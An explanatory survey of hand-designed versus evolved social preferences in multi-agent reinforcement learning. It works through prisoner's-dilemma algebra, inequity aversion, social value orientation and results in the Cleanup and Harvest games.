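# Hand-designed and learned social preferences in multi-agent reinforcement learning

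## Social dilemmas, rewards and the two sources of a preference

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever has brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in a shared environment, usually each with its own reward. When an action raises the reward of the agent that takes it but leaves the group worse off, agents that each maximise their own reward tend to settle into behaviour that is bad for all of them.

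A common remedy for social dilemmas is to give each agent a social preference. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) defines this as a term in the agent's objective that depends on how the other agents are doing. For example, an agent might gain a little when others gain, or lose a little when it pulls ahead of them. A person can write the term by hand, or an automatic search such as simulated evolution can try many candidates and keep the ones that work. Whether people or a search should supply the preference is an open question.

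### Agents, policies and Markov games

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. Here the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. The return is $\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% as much.

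The usual formal model for several agents is the Markov game. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a transition rule, and a set of actions and a reward function for each player. All players act at every step. The current state and the players' joint action determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. The game is called "Markov" because these depend on nothing earlier. If each player sees only part of the state, the game is partially observable.

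The simplest learners in such a game are independent. Each updates its policy from its own experience and treats its co-players (the other agents in the game) as part of the environment. But the co-players are learning too, so a policy that once yielded high rewards may yield low ones after they change their policies. Du and colleagues count this non-stationarity among the basic difficulties of the field.

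### From the prisoner's dilemma to sequential social dilemmas

The standard small example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, without consulting, whether to cooperate or defect. Take payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

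A player facing a cooperator gets a reward of 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. A player facing a defector gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) give the general conditions in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation (3 here), P for mutual defection (1), T for the "temptation" of exploiting a cooperator (5) and S for the "sucker" payoff from cooperating with a defector (0). A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The condition 2R > T + S ensures that steady cooperation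 beats taking turns at exploiting each other. It holds narrowly in this example, where 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

In a fishery or an irrigation system, people cooperate over months and to varying degrees, which a single choice models poorly. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined social dilemmas over policies instead of actions. Their definition starts with a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperative and one that counts as defecting. The policies play one another, and their long-run returns go into a two-by-two table. If the table satisfies the social dilemma inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

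That recipe covers two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended it to $N$. Write $R_c(\ell)$ for the average payoff of the cooperators when $\ell$ players cooperate, and $R_d(\ell)$ for the average payoff of the defectors. The conditions become:

1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$.
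2. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited by defectors: $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$.
3. Fear, greed or both tempt players to defect. Fear means $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ when the number of cooperators $i$ is small; greed means the same inequality when $i$ is large.

(Read literally, $R_c(0)$ averages over no cooperators at all. It stands for what a cooperator earns when everyone else defects.)

### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

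Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in two games that have since become standard. In each, five players move around a grid for 1,000 steps, see only a 15-by-15 window, and get a reward of 1 for every apple they eat.

Cleanup is a public goods game, in which someone has to give something up to supply a resource that everybody shares. Apples grow in a field fed by a separate river, which fills with waste. Apple growth falls linearly to zero as the waste builds up. Hughes and colleagues report in their paper's supplement that new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the river. Every episode begins with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) stresses that an agent cannot harvest while it cleans.

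Harvest is a commons game in which agents are tempted to take too many apples. An eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain within two grid steps. The chance of regrowth at each step is 0.005 with one apple in that range, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. If the nearby apples remain, regrowth takes 20 steps on average in a dense patch and 200 steps next to a single apple. Agents cooperate by leaving some apples uneaten so that others can grow back.

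Players in both games also carry a fining beam. A hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, and no one loses points on a miss. The beam lets players punish free-riders, but each hit lowers the group's total by 51 points, the value of 51 apples.

The rules vary between studies, so apple totals from different papers are not directly comparable. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), cleaning reduces a player's reward by 1, and a fined player is also removed from the game for 25 steps. *Gossip Agents* (2026) replaces the fine in Harvest with a time-out beam, and Mohamed and colleagues use seven players in their version of Harvest.

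Testing whether Harvest and Cleanup are dilemmas in the sense defined above requires a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, which can't be derived from the rules alone. Hughes and colleagues produced these policies by altering the games. In Harvest, they forced some agents to show restraint by barring them from gathering apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the remaining agents a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Based on the payoffs from these mixed groups, both games met the conditions.

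### Why independent selfish learners fail

Hughes and colleagues trained selfish agents with A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and the agents did not find good group outcomes in either Cleanup or Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues used PPO, another standard algorithm, and their selfish agents rarely cleaned in Cleanup. In Harvest, agents with one of Mohamed and colleagues' social preferences earned twice the collective return of the selfish agents and ate their apples, on average, four times later in the episode.

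Hughes and colleagues trace the failure to two difficulties. One is collective action. If enough co-players already clean the river, the last agent does best by staying in the field and eating. If nobody cleans, an agent that leaves for the river grows apples that the four agents still in the field are better placed to eat. The group needs only some of its agents to clean, but independent learners have no means of settling who goes. In Harvest the same problem appears as mistrust, since any apple one agent spares can be taken by another.

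The other difficulty is temporal credit assignment, which means connecting an act with consequences that arrive much later. Eating the last apple of a patch gives an immediate reward of 1. The loss is the apples that fail to appear over the following hundreds of steps, and the learner never receives a negative reward for the mistake. Discounting shrinks whatever part of the loss the learner does detect. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when, over a short enough horizon, the policy with the highest reward is always a defecting one. Both games meet this definition.

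Solving only one of these problems would not be enough. A selfish agent would still leave the cleaning to others even if it were perfectly far-sighted, and a perfectly coordinated group would still strip the orchard if it looked only ten steps ahead.

Selfish learners can also reach a tolerable total reward without cooperating. *Gossip Agents* describes how this happened in earlier work on Harvest with the time-out beam. Agents first explore, then over-harvest until the orchard collapses. Finally, they learn to use the beam to remove rivals from play, and the few who remain live off the regrowth. The harvest becomes sustainable again because fewer agents are eating, even though none of them holds back, so a researcher who looked only at the state of the orchard could mistake exclusion for cooperation.

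Better general reasoning does not eliminate the problem either. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of five identical language-model agents in extended versions of both games, using models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. Every team eventually exhausted the apples in the Harvest version, and fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning in the Cleanup version. The comparison with reward-trained agents is loose because the language-model agents relied on notes and reasoning instead of reward training, they had to discover hidden rules as they played, and each model faced only three sampled configurations per game. Still, the failure should not be attributed to primitive learning algorithms.

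### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The bluntest fix is to give every agent the group's total reward. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite, includes this "common reward" as a baseline. Du and colleagues explain that a shared reward doesn't distinguish the agent whose action earned it from one that did nothing, so some agents become lazy. Hughes and colleagues object on principle that training on joint reward assumes away what they want to study, which is how individuals with their own interests come to cooperate.

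A social preference leaves the individual reward in place and adds to it. In the notation of Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, the total reward of agent $i$ is

$$r_i = r_i^{E} + u_i .$$

The first part, $r_i^{E}$, is the extrinsic reward, which the environment gives for events such as eating an apple or getting fined. The second, $u_i$, is the intrinsic reward, which the agent computes internally. The policy learns from the sum, but researchers normally judge the outcome by extrinsic reward alone, so an agent can't improve the group's score by accumulating intrinsic reward.

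Intrinsic reward is the wider category. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it mainly as a way to encourage exploration, for instance, and a bonus for visiting new places has nothing to do with anyone else's welfare. A social preference is the kind of intrinsic reward that depends on how the co-players are faring. (Mohamed and colleagues also test a variant that leaves the reward alone and puts the social term directly into the update of the policy. The aim is the same, though the learning behaves differently.)

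The prisoner's dilemma shows how such a term changes a game. Suppose each player adds $w$ times the other's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3 + 3w$ and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when $w$ exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $5w$ and defecting is worth $1 + w$, so cooperating is better when $w$ exceeds 1/4. Above 2/3, the dilemma disappears. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each player prefers to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, so a weight that is too small can replace the dilemma with a different problem.

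### The inner loop and the outer loop

Searching for $u_i$ requires two processes that run at different speeds. In the inner loop, the intrinsic reward stays fixed while agents learn policies from the total reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop changes the intrinsic reward. It lets agents train with a candidate reward, scores the results, keeps or discards the candidate according to the score, makes small random changes to the ones it keeps, and repeats. The score is called the selection objective, or fitness when the outer loop is evolution. The outer loop is much slower than the inner one. Wang and colleagues, for example, let agents gather 4 million steps of experience before evolution could act on a candidate.

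Hand design also has an outer loop, run by people. Hughes and colleagues used a preference called inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning less or more than its co-players. They tried a range of weights and reported the pair that gave the strongest results. So "hand-designed" describes where the formula came from, but they chose its weights by trial and error.

### Four choices

Any social preference, whatever its origin, rests on four choices.

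A designer or a learning process must determine which information enters a social preference. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe a running average of every player's past rewards, because players seldom collect apples at the same step and comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Wang and colleagues also tried using the future rewards that co-players expect. Mohamed and colleagues object that an agent outside a simulation has no access to another agent's reward signal. Their agents learn a model of their own reward and apply it to what they see happen to others.

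The effect of a preference also depends on its mathematical form. The weighted sum above uses the same information as a rule that subtracts $\beta$ times a player's lead over the other, but the two can lead to different behavior. Under the second rule, exploiting a cooperator is worth $5 - 5\beta$, so cooperating is better once $\beta$ exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, the player is never ahead, so defecting remains the better reply however large $\beta$ becomes. The second rule can therefore make cooperation the best reply only to cooperation, while a weighted sum with a large enough weight on the other player's reward makes it the best reply to either action.

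Then come the numerical weights, such as $w$ and $\beta$, whose thresholds have just appeared.

Finally, the objective used to judge the results can change which preference comes out best. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues found that the preference with the highest group total, 1,530 apples, left its poorest agent with nothing while two agents did 96% of the cleaning. Another preference produced about 12% less but shared both the apples and the work almost equally. It scored higher on Nash welfare, a geometric mean that drops towards zero when any agent has nothing, by 270 to 70.

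The hand-written preference of Hughes and colleagues and the evolved one of Wang and colleagues divide these choices as follows:

| Choice | Hughes and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Researchers: all players' past rewards | Researchers: all players' past or expected rewards |
| Form | Researchers, from a model in behavioural economics | Researchers fix a small neural network; evolution shapes the function inside it |
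| Weights | Researchers, by trying a range of values | Evolution |
| Judging objective | Researchers compare group outcomes | Researchers define the fitness: one agent's return or the whole group's |

In the learned approach, evolution sets the weights and part of the form. People still choose the information and the standard of success in both approaches, so the practical disagreement is about how to set the form and the weights.

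## The case for writing the preference by hand

A hand-written social preference is a line of algebra with one or two weights in it. A reader can see what it rewards and, in a small game, calculate which behaviour it favours before any agent trains. If that behaviour is unwanted, the designer can delete the term responsible. Researchers usually have to feed inputs to an evolved reward network and observe its outputs to learn what it favours.

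Economists and psychologists devised the standard formulas to describe people. According to Hughes and colleagues, one of these formulas, inequity aversion, has explained how people play several laboratory games, including the ultimatum, dictator, trust and public goods games. A designer who borrows such a formula therefore starts from a kind of concern for others that people actually show.

People also show less attractive motives. Alongside prosocial and altruistic orientations, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists a competitive one, the wish to maximise the gap between one's own outcome and everyone else's. A designer who writes the preference by hand can leave this orientation out. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) limited their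 agents to preferences ranging from selfish to altruistic, excluding competitive ones, though they did so for comparability with earlier work.

The algebra is easiest with two players who each make one choice. Much of the evidence below concerns how well the predictions hold up in Cleanup and Harvest, where five players each make a thousand choices.

### Adding the other player's payoff

The simplest formula comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. A prosocial agent $i$ with a partner $j$ maximises

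$$U_i = (1-a)\,r_i + a\,r_j .$$

At $a = 0$ the agent is selfish, at $a = 0.5$ it weighs both payoffs equally, and at $a = 1$ it is selfless. Dividing by $1-a$ leaves the agent's choices unchanged and gives $r_i + w\,r_j$ with $w = a/(1-a)$, the weighted sum from the previous section. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player's own payoffs become:

| Outcome | Selfish | $w = 1/2$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
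| Both cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

At $w = 1$, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. At $w = 1/2$, the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player, so two players with this weight end up with one exploiting the other, whereas two selfish players would both defect.

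The thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4 from the previous section are cases of a general rule in the payoffs T, R, P and S. Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when

$$w > \frac{T-R}{R-S} = \frac{5-3}{3-0} = \frac{2}{3},$$

and the better reply to a defector when

$$w > \frac{P-S}{T-P} = \frac{1-0}{5-1} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Each numerator is what the player gives up by cooperating, and each denominator is what the other player gains from it. In terms of $a$, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.2. They depend on the payoffs: if mutual defection paid 2.5 instead of 1, the second threshold on the weight would rise to 1, and a weight between 2/3 and 1 would make players copy each other instead of doing the opposite. A designer can predict this change only if they know the payoffs.

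The formula also guarantees that an agent with $a \le 0.5$ will accept a loss to itself only if the total payoff rises, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out. Such an agent gives the other player's gain no more weight than its own loss, so the gain must be larger than the loss to outweigh it. Above 0.5 this guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may sacrifice a lot to give its partner a little.

Their main subject was the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting together, but hunting alone goes badly and foraging is safe. Suppose joint hunting pays 2, foraging pays 1 and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. At $a = 0.5$ the threshold drops to 37.5%, because the player now also gives weight to its partner's loss from hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's $a$ always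 widens the range of starting beliefs from which both players learn to hunt. They also prove that giving even one player some value of $a$ makes joint hunting the only outcome that learning can settle on. When foraging pays the same whatever the partner does, as in this example and in their simulations, that value is 1, or complete selflessness, so the first result matters more in practice.

In simulated pairs, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five players, the results depended on the game and on who interacted with whom. On a star-shaped network, where four agents interact only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five interacted with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort by any player determines the success of a joint project, the group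 coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also identify drawbacks. If an agent's actions barely affect its partner's payoff, the added term is mostly noise and slows learning. If the partner can't adapt, the agent does better to stay selfish. In a true social dilemma, a prosocial agent risks being exploited. A later section discusses this risk.

### Penalising inequality

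The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different formula in 1999, in which agents care about gaps between payoffs instead of the payoffs of others as such. As Hughes and colleagues restate it, player $i$ among $N$ players gets

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The weight $\alpha$ penalises earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and $\beta$ penalises earning more (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues loosely compare $\alpha$ to envy and $\beta$ to guilt.

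In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator prefers to cooperate once $\beta$ exceeds 0.4, as the previous section showed. Mutual cooperation then becomes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever the weights, because a player who switches to cooperating loses a point and falls behind the other player.

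Guilt therefore makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. Envy makes cooperation harder to reach because it lowers the value of being exploited from 0 to $-5\alpha$. With $\beta = 0.6$ and no envy, a player should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to do the same. With $\alpha = 1$, it needs to be about 86% sure. Envy doesn't help cooperation in this game because an envious player can act on it only by defecting. In Cleanup and Harvest, an envious player can also use the fining beam.

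The human evidence for the formula includes the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger. A purely self-interested person would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%. Hughes and colleagues tested their agents' preferences in small grid versions of this experiment and found that both terms affected behaviour as the formula predicts. Two agents were placed in separate rooms, and one could press a button to move apples. Selfish agents never pressed it. Guilty agents pressed it to give apples away, even when the apples came out of their own supply. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, though they gained nothing by it.

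### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs from a single round. For games of 1,000 steps, Hughes and colleagues replaced each player's reward in the two penalty terms with the running record of past rewards mentioned earlier. This smoothed trace is

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how fast old rewards fade.

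Smoothing changes the effect of a given weight. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.95, an apple would add 1 to its eater's trace at once, 0.95 at the next step, and so on, for a total of 20. An agent ahead of all its co-players would pay a guilt penalty at each of those steps, for a total of $20\beta$ before discounting. At $\beta = 0.05$, that total is 1, which equals the value of the apple. A weight far too small to matter in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore have a large effect in Cleanup, so the threshold of 0.4 doesn't apply there.

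Hughes and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. The larger weight is on being behind, which agrees with Fehr and Schmidt's argument that people mind being behind more than being ahead. But Hughes and colleagues chose the values for performance, and they describe the evidence even for the ordering as mixed. The evidence from people therefore supports the form of the preference much better than it supports the specific weights.

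They then trained groups of five agents with guilt or envy separately:

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large gain in collective return; two of the five agents do most of the cleaning; nearly the whole group has to be guilty | No gain |
| Harvest | Small gain when all five are guilty | Much larger gain in apples eaten; one envious agent in five is enough; fines waste much of it |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent is penalized for eating while others go without. It quickly learns by trial and error that it can reduce the penalty by cleaning the river, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat. An envious agent can fine those who eat, but a fine doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

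Harvest requires restraint, and guilt is a poor guide to it because whether an agent is ahead depends on which apples happen to be nearby. That changes from moment to moment and has little to do with whether the agent is stripping a patch. Envy works through the beam, which the envious agent uses to fine the fastest harvesters 50 points when they pull ahead, at about the time and place of their overharvesting. A learner can easily connect that fine with what it was just doing, even if it could never have traced the loss of future apples to its own overharvesting.

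If that account is right, the timing of the intrinsic reward is essential. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the reward. In Cleanup, guilt no longer helped when it was delayed. In Harvest, useful policing emerged only when envy coincided with over-harvesting. The preferences seem to work largely by giving short-sighted learners an early signal of long-term harm, a different purpose from that of Fehr and Schmidt's formula in one-shot games.

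A short calculation in the paper's supplement helps explain why the two emotions need such different numbers of agents. Over a short horizon, let cooperators earn $c$ and defectors earn $d$, with $d > c$, and let $x$ of $N$ players cooperate. Guilt costs a defector $b$ times its lead over the group average, which leaves it with

$$d - b\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}.$$

This falls below $c$ only when $x/N > 1/b$. With $b = 2$, guilt makes cooperation the better choice only when more than half the group already cooperates. For envy, the calculation assumes that fines affect defectors more strongly than envy and fines together affect cooperators. If the difference in strength is $b'$, cooperation is the better choice while $x/N < 1 - 1/b'$. So envy can start cooperation in a group of defectors, while guilt can only sustain it in a group that already has some cooperators. Hughes and colleagues suggest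 that agents in Cleanup discover cleaning by chance early in training and agents in Harvest discover over-harvesting, which would match guilt to the first game and envy to the second. The envy result depends heavily on the assumption that fines fall mainly on defectors, which the model doesn't derive.

Envy succeeded in Harvest, but the fines reduced collective return, which counts them as well as apples. Hughes and colleagues call the losses huge and the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient. They note that people in laboratory experiments also spend heavily on punishment.

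They acknowledged other weaknesses. Success depends on matching the right half of the formula to the task. Guilty agents are easy to exploit (discussed in a later section). Agents react to rewards already received instead of predicting what comes next, which causes problems in games with a lot of chance. The designer must also choose the proportion of averse agents. They expected hard problems at scale to need a hybrid approach.

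A recent attempt to use the same preference went worse. When Mohamed and colleagues gave inequity-averse agents access to everyone's true rewards in their seven-player Harvest, the final collective return averaged −1,935, as agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. In Cleanup, a strong penalty on being ahead led agents to stop eating. These results don't refute the earlier one, because the learning algorithm, group size and tuning all differed, but they do show that the formula alone determines little of the outcome.

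### Aiming for a ratio of rewards

Social value orientation gives the agent a target for how rewards should divide between itself and others. McKee and colleagues took it from social psychology, where interdependence theory holds that people don't act on the payoffs a game gives them but on a version transformed by their own preferences. Let $\bar r_{-i}$ be the average reward of the other players. The reward angle is

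$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

which is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° when it gets nothing and they get something. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ and loses utility in proportion to its distance from the target:

$$U_i = r_i - k\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\bigr| .$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the target changes when the agent cooperates. Let $k$ be the penalty per degree. With a target of 45°, exploiting a cooperator and being exploited each incur a penalty of $45k$, and the two equal outcomes incur none. The agent cooperates with a cooperator if $45k > 2$ but never cooperates with a defector, so the preference behaves like inequity aversion. With a target of 90°, the agent cooperates with a defector when $45k > 1$ and with a cooperator when $45k > 2$, the same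 pattern as adding a share of the other player's payoff to its own. The same formula can therefore produce either kind of preference, depending on the target.

The formula also penalizes an agent with a target of 0° whenever others earn anything. McKee and colleagues call this agent individualistic, even though the penalty means it isn't indifferent to others.

The angle ignores the size of the rewards, so an agent aiming for 45° is as content with one apple each as with a hundred. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. They chose $k$ by a sweep over altruistic populations, 0.2 for Harvest and 0.1 for Cleanup, and then measured collective return and equality, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent takes everything:

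| Targets in the population | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents with a preference for equal shares earned almost nothing in Cleanup. The two-player calculation suggests a plausible reason, which is that mutual defection already satisfies that preference, but McKee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

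The uniform altruists earned more reward in total but divided it very unevenly. Every agent preferred that the others have the apples, but some had to eat them, so most agents specialised in supporting the group and a few collected the reward, against their stated preference. Drawing the targets from a range of values avoided this. In mixed populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste, left more of the last apples in a patch uneaten and kept further away from other harvesters, so the target had roughly the effect its definition implies.

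The formula worked as intended for individual agents, but the best group needed a distribution of targets that nobody would have derived from the two-player algebra. McKee and colleagues suggest using evolutionary methods to find good distributions.

### Altruism and fairness as separate weights

Adding the other player's payoff encourages contribution but tolerates lopsided results, and penalising inequality does roughly the reverse. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both into one formula. For two players it is

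$$U_i = \bigl(s\,R_i^{\rho} + (1-s)\,R_j^{\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the players' returns, $s$ is the weight on the agent's own return, and $\rho$, which is at most 1, controls the concern for equality. Take $s = 0.5$ and returns of 9 and 1. At $\rho = 1$ the utility is 5, the plain average. At $\rho = 0.5$ it is 4, as $\rho$ approaches 0 it falls to 3, and for very negative $\rho$ it approaches 1, the poorer player's return. Returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5 throughout. (The paper's text gives $\rho = 0$ as the value at which agents ignore inequality, but in the formula that value is 1.)

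Using returns instead of past rewards addresses one of the weaknesses that Hughes and colleagues acknowledged. An agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples that follow, whereas a trace of past rewards would record only that the agent has eaten nothing.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. After a sweep, they chose $s = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, so each agent put more weight on its partner than on itself. Both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity-averse agents and none for agents trained on the pair's average reward. These pairs earned about 310 points per episode, compared with about 180 for average-reward pairs, 140 for inequity-averse pairs and 120 for selfish pairs. The average-reward pairs cleaned nearly as much in total, but one agent did all of it.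 With the normal beam, the advantage shrank, and both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs.

The two weights had fairly distinct effects. Lowering $s$ increased cleaning, until agents became so selfless that equality collapsed. Lowering $\rho$ left cleaning about the same but spread the work and the apples more evenly. At least in this game, a designer who wants fairer shares without changing total effort can therefore lower $\rho$.

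The evidence from Harvest is weaker. The combined preference scored highest there too, with 720 points per episode against 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity-averse ones, but each method had only one training run. When Wei and colleagues varied $\rho$ in groups of five, values between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and even −10 didn't stop harvests from declining over training. They also report that their agents tend not to punish free-riders. Almost all of the method's success comes from experiments with pairs, where each agent has only one partner to treat fairly.

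### Measuring the weight in people

Inequity aversion, social value orientation and the combined formula came from theory, but the researchers who gave them to learning agents chose the weights by testing a range of values. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to take the weight from human data. They used a public brain-imaging dataset in which 40 people chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for themselves and a partner. Participants rated their happiness every few trials. Mehta and Shah estimated how much a partner's bad outcome lowered the participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice, then subtracted the same effect when the partner had made the choice. They used the difference, 1.118, as the guilt weight.

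They then trained two agents on a similar lottery. The agent making the choice earned its own payoff minus the weight times its partner's shortfall, the amount by which a risky choice left the partner below the lottery's average payout:

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| People in the same situation | 0.484 | – |

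The calibrated agents came closest to human behaviour but had the lowest welfare of the four, so imitating people more closely does not necessarily make the group better off.

However, the measured weight is weak evidence. Its standard error is 7.39 and its p-value is 0.44. A conventional 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16, which includes values that would mean strong pleasure at a partner's misfortune. Mehta and Shah describe the method as neurally grounded, but they used only the happiness ratings and none of the brain recordings. They also used a change on a 100-point happiness scale as a multiplier on lottery payoffs, although the units don't match. Each condition had only one training seed. The share of safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, so an ordinary sweep would probably have found a value that fits at least as well. Measuring weights in people is still a sensible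 idea, but this study doesn't yet support it.

### Judging others' outcomes without seeing their rewards

The formulas so far all take the other agents' rewards as input, which agents outside a simulator generally can't see. Mohamed and colleagues keep the formulas but replace that input.

Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. The agent keeps a smoothed trace of these estimates, like that of Hughes and colleagues, and uses the trace in an ordinary social preference. Rare rewards are harder to model, because an agent that only cleans may stop seeing apples and lose track of what they are worth. Mohamed and colleagues therefore have each agent keep retraining its model on stored moments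 when it received a reward.

They also add a look-ahead, which uses the agent's estimate of future reward to judge how promising another agent's position is. In Cleanup, a trace alone makes the agent that just ate seem much better off than the one cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. In fully visible Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead produced more than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards, and their poorest member earned more than twice as much. Agents with this preference shared apples and cleaning almost equally in the previous section's comparison.

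The point at which the estimate enters the learning process also matters. Inequity aversion worked only as part of the reward, where being ahead brings a penalty that the agent can learn to avoid. A purely benevolent preference, which adds others' average outcome to the agent's own, generally worked better in the policy update, where an action gets credit if it leaves other agents better off than expected.

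The cleanest test was Escape Room. With five agents, at least three have to pull a lever at the same step, each taking a penalty of 1, to open a door that gives a reward of 10 to every agent standing at it. The highest possible total reward is 17. Selfish agents never pull the lever and receive nothing. The best self-referenced agents reached 17, as did agents with access to true rewards, but the same individuals took the penalty in every episode. Adding a running record of each agent's rewards spread the penalty among the agents, but the total reward fell to about a quarter of the optimum because the agents had no information about whose turn it was.

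Harvest was harder for self-referenced agents. The benevolent ones doubled the return, as noted in the previous section, but benevolent agents with true rewards produced even more, though one agent got most of the extra apples. Mohamed and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the beam, whose penalty of 50 dominates what the reward model learns.

The self-referenced method only partly answers the objection about hidden rewards. During training, each agent still receives the other agents' observations and actions. A self-driving car, for example, can see another car brake but can't access its sensor feed. The method also recovers others' rewards only if all agents value the same things. When two of five agents in Cleanup valued apples at 2 instead of 1, the self-referenced agents still divided returns more evenly than agents given the true rewards, but no group gave more apples to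 the agents that valued them more.

Restricting each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window caused a sharper failure, in which cooperation collapsed under inequity aversion in the reward but held up under the benevolent preference. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, so Mohamed and colleagues tested the look-ahead. Removing it partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents with true rewards destroyed cooperation there too. With a small window, the look-ahead creates false gaps between agents, and inequity-averse agents respond to them. The researchers could trace the fault to one term because the preference consists of separate terms that a person can switch off, although there was no sign in the formula that this one would fail.

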